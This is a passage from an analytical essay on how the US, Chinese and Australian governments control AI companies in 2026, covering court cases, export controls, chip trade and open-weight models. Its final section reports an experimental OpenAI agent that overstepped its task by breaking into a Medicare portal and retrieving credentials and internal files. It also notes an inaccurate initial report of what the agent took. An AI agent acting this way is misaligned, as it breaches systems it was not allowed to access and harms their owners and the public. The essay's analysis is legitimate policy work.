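| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| **Ruling** | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| **Position in November** | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

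In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. She did not order the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the military reject a supplier's terms, but not use that disagreement as grounds for attacking the rest of the supplier's business.

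The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April they weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, and declined to suspend the designation. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI models was a reason for concern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern would apply to every frontier model, including those of the eight companies the Pentagon had just signed up.

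In September a D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth only had to act reasonably. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority did not think the law required a hostile motive, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did. The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping a procedure the law requires before an exclusion.

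Some of the technical evidence was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after installation, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

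On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, and the case was still open that month. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

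### What the Pentagon gained

The dispute shows that the Pentagon has a fairly narrow power to block. It can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but it has not been able to make Anthropic accept the two uses, which was its original aim. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. A company that can raise that much private money can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

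The Pentagon also found it hard to give up Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats CNBC reporting that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks had broken down. In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, treated Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate, government-wide matter because it could find and repair software flaws. By November he was saying the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities.

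A government may not need control over any AI company if several compete to supply it. If one company refuses a use, officials can turn to another that accepts it, so competition for contracts partly replaces government orders. This weakens the argument that market forces reduce state control, at least where the government is a customer. Officials can't switch suppliers when only one company has the capability they want, as they seem to have feared was the case with Mythos.

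In June Trump signed a memorandum that applies this lesson to future purchases. It directs agencies to buy from several companies and to ensure that no supplier can disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on without prior approval. It also calls for secure government computing facilities and a reserve of outside experts. This comes closer to positive control than any other American measure in 2026, since the government would decide how a system behaves after buying it. But the memorandum binds agencies. It affects companies only through contracts they choose to sign, and does not let officials tell a company what model to build next.

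### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that created a voluntary system for government review of AI models before release. The National Security Agency administers classified tests of how well models can hack. Developers whose models qualify may give the government access up to 30 days before release. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no compulsory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

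Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May. He rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). NOTUS reports that the original plan would have given agencies 90 days with a new model.

The order by itself gives the government neither positive control nor blocking power, because a company can decline the review and release its model anyway. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release powerful models. Companies may still prefer to cooperate. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and said the system could become a basis for more substantial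 oversight.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Within hours the company had switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which were foreign.

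Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. DW reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day under an agreement with the government.

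This is a much clearer case of blocking power than the Pentagon dispute. One letter removed a company's best products from the world market in an evening. The June order had stated only that it did not itself create a licensing requirement, so officials could still use their existing powers under export law. The agreement that followed suggests that a government can use blocking power to bargain for changes it could not simply order, although Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

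The directive covered access to finished models. Anthropic could still train new models and sell its older ones, and the companies themselves chose the longer training pauses later in the year. The government's ability to stop sales would only partly reassure a rival state that fears what an American company is developing internally. Export law also gives officials a weaker basis for restricting a model that only Americans use.

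### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with the heads of six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use to keep them from hacking into systems or helping with biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor are each to check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board is to review the audits and make the company fix any problems.

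The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The company chooses its auditor, and the audit reports go to its own directors, so officials may learn less from the process than one would expect from an audit.

The first real deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are supposed to set up their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce controls. By 31 January 2027, they are supposed to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. None of these dates had arrived at the time of the meeting, so it is too early to know whether any company will miss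 one or what the White House would do if one did.

The accord shows neither positive control nor blocking power, because it depends on the companies' consent. The government has added some pressure on them. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether AI companies can be held responsible for harm under existing liability laws, and must report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation that lawyers expect to compel testimony and documents. The commission might have an easier case against a company that publicly promises an audit and then doesn't carry it out. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering making the commitments legally binding.

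Policy over the year only partly fits Johansen and Kruck's theory. The administration used hard regulation when it was buying AI for the military or worried about foreign access. It mostly relied on soft regulation for the development of frontier models. The theory predicts soft regulation when rivalry between states is moderate, but few people in Washington would have described relations with China that way.

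Party politics explains this part better. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order imposing testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, as Linklaters notes. The president had changed, while AI development had not slowed and China was no less of a rival. This suggests that Johansen and Kruck dismissed the influence of parties and individual leaders too firmly, though it doesn't refute them, because their history concerns weapons and ends in the early 2020s.

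### Whether Washington cannot or will not

Washington's weak control over its AI companies may be a political choice. Congress could require a licence to train or release a frontier model. Agencies could attach safety conditions to all their purchases, and the Defense Production Act lets a president make companies accept and prioritize government orders. The administration threatened to use that law against Anthropic but blacklisted the company instead. It was presumably also able to adopt a longer review period, since it came within hours of doing so before backing away, by most accounts because one former adviser objected.

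The appeals court's ruling has since made the government's powers look larger. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. If the ruling survives, officials can threaten any defence supplier with exclusion over a contract term.

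The usual reply is that using these powers would damage the expertise the government needs. Anthropic's case partly supports this. The company had written restrictions into its contracts and had also trained some of them into its models. If the government had requisitioned Claude, the model would still have had those trained restrictions, and the government would have needed Anthropic's engineers, or people equally good, to change it. Legally compelling reluctant engineers to do their best work is much harder than compelling a company to deliver a product.

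Some engineers were reluctant. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day Amodei refused, more than 100 Google workers asked their chief scientist for similar limits on military use of Google's models. Industry associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. The June directive affected expertise more directly by barring some of Anthropic's staff from the models they worked on.

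But companies were still willing to work with the government after the blacklist. Eight had signed agreements for classified work by May, and Anthropic joined the accord in September. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the reply, although a shortage of good people may take years to show, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's engineers are working less hard than they could.

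How much control is worth having depends on how quickly expertise declines as control grows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company left alone produces 100 units of work, 40 per cent of which serves the government's purposes. Partial control raises that share to 70 per cent and full control to 100 per cent, but both reduce the company's output.

| | Share serving the government | Output if experts mind a little | Useful to the government | Output if experts mind a lot | Useful to the government |
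|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No control** | 40% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| **Partial control** | 70% | 75 | 52.5 | 60 | 42 |
| **Full control** | 100% | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Partial control is best in both cases, and full control is disastrous if the experts mind a lot. Partial control would be worse than none only if it reduced the company's output by more than about 43 units. The loss of expertise is therefore a strong argument against nationalising AI companies or forcing their engineers to work on weapons, but a weaker one against checking models before release, which mostly means that engineers have to wait. The example also exaggerates the case for control by assuming that work that doesn't serve the government is worthless to it, when a country also benefits from commercial AI.

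Washington therefore seems unable to exercise full positive control without losing much of what it wants to control, and unwilling to use all its blocking power. It has stopped a release but has not tried to stop a company from training a model, so the extent of that power is uncertain. Foreign governments may not expect the restraint to last. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the Anthropic dispute and the June memorandum as evidence of growing state intervention, and concludes that the American government will not let AI suppliers keep their own "red lines" in national security contracts.

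## Chinese AI companies, chips and open models

Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad that they could not buy at home, and they publish many of their best models for anyone to copy. They do this even though Chinese officials can cancel a share sale or take a seat on a company's board with little fear of the courts. Those powers should make the AI security dilemma milder in China if weak state control over companies drives it. Beijing has allowed some of the companies' chip rentals and model releases and failed to stop others, and outsiders often can't tell which.

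### Beijing's hold over private companies

The Communist Party has branches inside most large technology companies, and Chinese law requires companies to support them. A branch in a private firm seldom has a formal vote on business decisions, but it keeps officials informed and warns managers early about what the party would dislike. The state also buys very small shareholdings that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the three seats on its board.

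A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must also register it with the cyberspace regulator and show that its answers stay within political limits. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules for such services as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. These arrangements help officials find out what a company is doing and stop it, but they are much less useful for deciding what a research team should try next.

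The technology crackdown of 2020–21 showed how far Chinese officials would go to control companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Ten days later they halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Ant Group, a payments company he controlled. In April 2021 officials fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That summer they removed the ride-hailing app Didi from Chinese app stores days after the company listed in New York. They also banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects.

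The companies complied, but Chinese technology firms lost more than $1 trillion of market value, and founders and investors had good reason to avoid anything that might annoy a regulator. It is hard to say how much of the loss the crackdown caused, because Covid lockdowns, a property slump and American threats to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges also pushed share prices down. Chinese officials seem to have decided the damage was too great, because they later softened their tone, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other founders to a widely publicised meeting. The Chinese government seems to face the same trade-off between competence and control that Johansen and Kruck found in Washington.

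Another guest was Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek had released its R1 model a month earlier. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, where a state planner would not have looked for an AI company. Webster suspects that its success surprised many Chinese officials as well as foreigners, since both had thought China was further behind. If he is right, officials are unlikely to have been directing the work.

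### Keeping AI in the country

In 2026 Beijing worried mainly about AI leaving China. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. Soon afterwards the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of proprietary AI as a national security offence.

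Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit software flaws, and that Washington might use it against China. This is fairly direct evidence for a claim in Shaw's paraphrase of Johnson, that states react to what foreign companies build. But the authorities feared Washington rather than Anthropic itself. Tighter control of Chinese models would also do little to protect Chinese networks from Mythos.

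On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Companies had to begin registering exports immediately, while the rules were still a draft. No earlier revision of the list had included a registration requirement, and ChinaTalk thinks officials want better information before they decide what to license.

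The draft covers the weights and source code of models that pass certain thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these as two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Press accounts differ on whether the training data must also include data that China classes as important.

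These thresholds cover different models. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each fragment. A hypothetical model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and learns from 30 trillion fragments would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the model would still be large enough to need a licence. The size limit therefore lets Beijing control models from companies that are short of chips. The ranking test is odder, because a company can't know in advance whether its model will reach the top ten, and a model could escape control because its competitors improved.

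Much depends on how a model reaches its foreign users.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| **Through a website, an app or a paid online connection** | Not covered |
| **From weights that are already public** | Not covered |
| **From a new open-source release** | Simplified procedures, such as automatic licences |
| **From servers abroad that the Chinese company owns** | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
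| **By licensing or buying the underlying technology** | An export, which companies must already register |

The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI safe and controllable and cited the risk of attacks on infrastructure and defence systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). By 22 October, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account linked to state media cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). An announcement from such an account within a week suggests that Beijing wanted to calm foreign customers. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting models continue to flow while making clear that it can stop them.

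### How well military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, money and people between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. If it works as well as many American officials have feared, a Chinese chatbot company is already close to being a military supplier.

Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argued that Washington often treated military-civil fusion as an achievement when it was an ambition. State-owned groups still dominated military contracts, and private companies had trouble breaking in. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined AI contracts that the Chinese military had published. They found that the old defence companies and institutes still led, but many newer private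 firms and civilian universities were also winning work. Their data exclude secret contracts, and a contract notice doesn't show whether the product was any good. Together, the studies suggest that fusion has made some progress, but slowly and unevenly.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and asserts, without giving evidence, that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. The companies may well have few or no military contracts, but contracts matter less when companies publish their models' weights. The Chinese army can download DeepSeek's models without a military-civil fusion policy. The American army can download them too, so the models themselves give China no exclusive advantage.

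### Nvidia's H20 and H200

American export controls have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, and over the next year and a half the American and Chinese governments took turns blocking the trade.

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Bans the H20 | |
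| **Summer 2025** | Allows H20 sales again | Tells companies to stop buying |
| **December 2025 to January 2026** | Allows the H200 for approved buyers | Considers limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips |
| **By May 2026** | Has approved ten buyers | Gives guidance that leads them to hold back |
| **July to October 2026** | Leaves its permission in place | Lets in small quantities |
| **November 2026** | Restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries | Still withholds approval for large imports |

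Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20 chips when Beijing, citing security concerns, told companies to stop buying them. Nvidia then stopped production, leaving thousands of finished parts unused at a packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had more success in Washington. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. He also agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from AI chip sales to China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to* reports. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. American officials seem to have accepted a version of Huang's argument, since Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export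 saga, as it happened* reports that they hoped controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. But the administration refused Huang's request to sell Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the strict conditions attached to the permission. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to pass through the United States for independent testing, where the government charged a 25 per cent tariff. Chinese officials reportedly feared that chips sent by this route might arrive with hidden weaknesses, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

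Beijing also had an industrial reason to refuse. If American officials were selling the H200 to slow China's chip industry, Chinese officials could protect that industry by keeping the H200 out. They considered making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each order. In July they reportedly offered to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models.

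Few of the chips seem to have reached mainland China. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to deliver a first batch of 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), but by May it had delivered none. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Reported legal deliveries so far therefore probably total tens of thousands.

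The number cannot be determined from Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, but this covers its whole Hopper series, including the H200. Even if all of that money had paid for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost only $4,000 each, which is implausibly low. The figure must therefore exclude most of the stockpile, perhaps because Nvidia had not yet counted it as sold or had recorded the sales elsewhere.

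On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and gave no reason. Huang had left the company the week before, after reports about his private life, including reports that he had a relationship with a woman under American investigation for possibly helping Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* calls him the loudest advocate of exports to China. His earlier success shows how much one company could influence American policy, though that influence achieved little without Beijing's agreement.

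### Getting round both governments

Some chips entered mainland China through intermediaries. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) there, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices are evidence of smuggling, but the threefold increase for servers with the older H200 also suggests that smugglers were bringing in far fewer chips than buyers wanted.

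Prosecutors have found some of the smuggling routes. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly hiding the real destination of servers from the manufacturers. Dodge and Hochberg say Claude largely wrote that passage. More recently, researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Even if the method is sound, it identifies only the type of chip and not its location, so a Chinese company could have trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai or on rented ones in Malaysia.

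Renting chips was probably the easier choice. As American controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. Data centres there could sell computing time to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 American rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company but did not state whether this included chips the company only rented. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

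A rule released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200s. The department also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

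For three years, then, companies got round the controls partly because American officials had not decided whether to stop them. Officials still seemed divided in November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the official announcement credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department issued it. It is also unclear whether a data centre in Johor can find out who ultimately owns each of its customers.

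ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complied with the American rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Beijing could in principle stop these orders, as it did with the H20. If it allows them, that will suggest it has not yet found enough Chinese chips to replace the Nvidia cards.

### Why companies give their models away

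A Chinese company has good reasons to publish a model's weights, even though doing so gives away something expensive. Foreign developers are more likely to trust a little-known supplier if they can run the model on their own machines. A good open model also attracts investors and engineers, and may bring in paying customers for the company's online services.

The shortage of chips gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster points out that a company with too few chips must choose between serving users and training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, and the company keeps more of its chips for training. American export controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that later alarmed Washington. The size of this effect is uncertain, since Meta published its Llama models without any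 shortage of chips.

The Chinese government benefits as well. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and undercut American companies that charge high prices for closed ones. Dodge and Hochberg see this as a strategy to damage American companies by training on the output of their models and releasing the results. After DeepSeek published R1, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in one day. Open releases do hurt American companies, but a company short of chips and customers would probably have published its models even if Beijing had no such strategy.

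Webster is confident that Beijing could have prevented the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, so he infers that officials considered the risks acceptable. He doubts that they worry much about dissidents using open models, because dissidents would still have to reach people through closely monitored platforms. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more likely reason for a future ban. Two months after he wrote this, the October draft listed cyberattacks among its reasons, which supports his guess so far.

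### Copies that nobody can recall

When Washington objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could switch it off within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled. DeepSeek cannot do this with a model it has published, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, share them, and retrain the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Later corrections reach only the users who choose to install them. Beijing's proposed export controls reflect this limit. They exclude technology already in the public domain, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

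Hardware limits who can use the largest models, though smaller ones run on much less. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 15 of these chips. Two eight-chip servers would be enough, and they cost $900,000 each in mainland China. A government, a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, and others could rent the equipment for a few days.

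*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) finds that open models regularly come close to the best closed ones within months, which lets countries without frontier companies obtain quite advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its general index. It also estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, which is close to ChinaTalk's more recent estimate.

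The gap seems wider for hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, and Webster reports that the two governments rated recent top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. A general index averages many skills, and developers have good reason to focus on the tests customers look at, so a company can catch up on the index well before it catches up in a specialised field.

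Anthropic revealed in April 2026 what Mythos could do. A seven-month lag would have put a similar model on the open internet by November, but the cyber assessment suggests that it will take longer. The delay helps defenders only if they use it to repair flaws. Once such a model is openly available, neither the US nor the Chinese government can decide who has the capability. They can still influence who gets more capable models, because the released copies do not improve by themselves and training a better model takes a great many chips.

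In July the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the US government to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States, according to Semafor. Both companies sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so they had a commercial interest in a restriction as well as a security argument for it. A restriction could keep Chinese models out of American banks and government agencies, where a hidden flaw might do harm, but people in other countries would still have the weights.

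### Directed, permitted or constrained

Chinese officials have told AI companies which chips to avoid and pressed them to run their models on Chinese processors. But there is little sign that officials chose what DeepSeek or Moonshot would build. Chinese companies decide which models to develop and whether to publish them, knowing that Beijing could stop them. They have less freedom in buying chips, because they face both American and Chinese restrictions, which sometimes conflict.

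Because Beijing could have stopped a model's release, foreigners have some reason to treat the release as the government's choice, even if officials merely saw no reason to interfere.

In the earlier stag hunt example, Washington needs to expect Beijing's restraint with a probability of two thirds before holding back itself. Suppose Beijing can make its companies comply with probability 0.95. If Washington thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Beijing wants restraint, it should expect restraint with probability 0.86, well above the threshold. If it thinks that chance is only 60 per cent, the probability of restraint falls to 0.57, and perfect control over companies would raise it only to 0.6. In China's case, uncertainty about the government's intentions probably matters more than uncertainty about its companies. Some Americans would put the chance that Beijing wants restraint far below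 60 per cent. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, think Beijing wants an arms control agreement on AI because it intends to cheat.

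## Governments facing foreign AI companies

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps) broke into an Australian government website. No government had ordered the break-in, and OpenAI says it did not intend it. According to Shaw, Johnson argues that states increasingly fear private firms as well as other states. If Johnson is right, Australia's response should show some of that fear. This is a limited test of the argument, because Australia is an American ally and a rival state might have reacted very differently.

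### An agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spent per person in the state of Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. The company uses such questions to train models to find and interpret public information. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. It ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the model turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

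IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account, which says that the model gained unauthorised access, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct how news of the incident spread.

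| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the portal |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old training and test runs |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| **11 September** | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
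| **15 September** | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| **19 September** | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| **24 September** | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. OpenAI's security staff had known about the breach for weeks by the time of that meeting.

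The email also said, wrongly, that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a brief for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia was checking its own logs, but the minister was still relying partly on OpenAI's description of what the model had done. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and one planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

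OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the breach and for the company's response. Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and instead sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said nobody had gone straight to ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He added that new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

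Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents and was spending over US$500,000 a day to search its records for more. A government has no comparable way to search a foreign company's records, so it will often depend on the company to tell it that an intrusion happened.

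### Whom Canberra held responsible

Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered the duties of AI firms, the adequacy of Australian law and the security of government networks, but did not mention the United States. Albanese later called OpenAI "very constructive and open", according to a Politico report cited in Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*.

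On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish its findings. Albanese promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the recommendations are weaker than the announcement, since under them officials need only "consider" mandatory reporting and the new offence.

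OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for the Medicare breach. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australian officials were worried about AI companies but continued to see foreign states as the adversaries. They treated OpenAI as a company to regulate, and wanted an explanation, prompt reports in future and an inspector with the power to fine. When the country's signals intelligence agency warned in October of an "unprecedented" AI threat, it named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

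An adversary of the United States would find it harder to believe that such a break-in was an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival government finds an American company's agent in its health ministry's network and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington sent it. The rival expects a company to report a genuine accident within a month 80 per cent of the time, but expects only 10 per cent of deliberate operations to come with such a report as cover. A report within the month would lower its estimate that Washington sent the agent to 3 per cent, while a month of silence would raise it to 53 per cent. OpenAI stayed silent for 29 days after recording the Medicare breach. Rules on prompt reporting could therefore help rivals tell an accident from an attack, as well as protect consumers.

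### The attack on Hugging Face

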